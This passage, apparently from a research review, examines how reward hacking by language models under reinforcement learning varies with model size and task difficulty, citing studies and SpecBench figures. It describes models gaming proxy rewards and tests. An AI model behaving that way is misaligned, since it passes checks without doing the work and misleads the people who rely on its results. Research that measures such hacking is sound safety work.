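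The starting point may explain some of that difference. Pan and colleagues trained their policies mainly on the proxy, whereas a language model has already learned much about ordinary answers before reinforcement learning begins. A larger model may start with better answers and therefore fewer failures that a judge would count as hacks. To test this, Yao and colleagues measured the hack rate only among responses that earned more proxy reward than the starting model's responses. With both rewards, this rate was higher than the overall hack rate at 2B and at 32B. Training therefore appears to have reinforced hacks at both sizes, not just failed to remove existing failures.

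All three language model studies compare models on the same tasks, but developers tend to give stronger models harder work. In SpecBench, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. A more capable model could therefore hack less on a given task and still hack more often in use.
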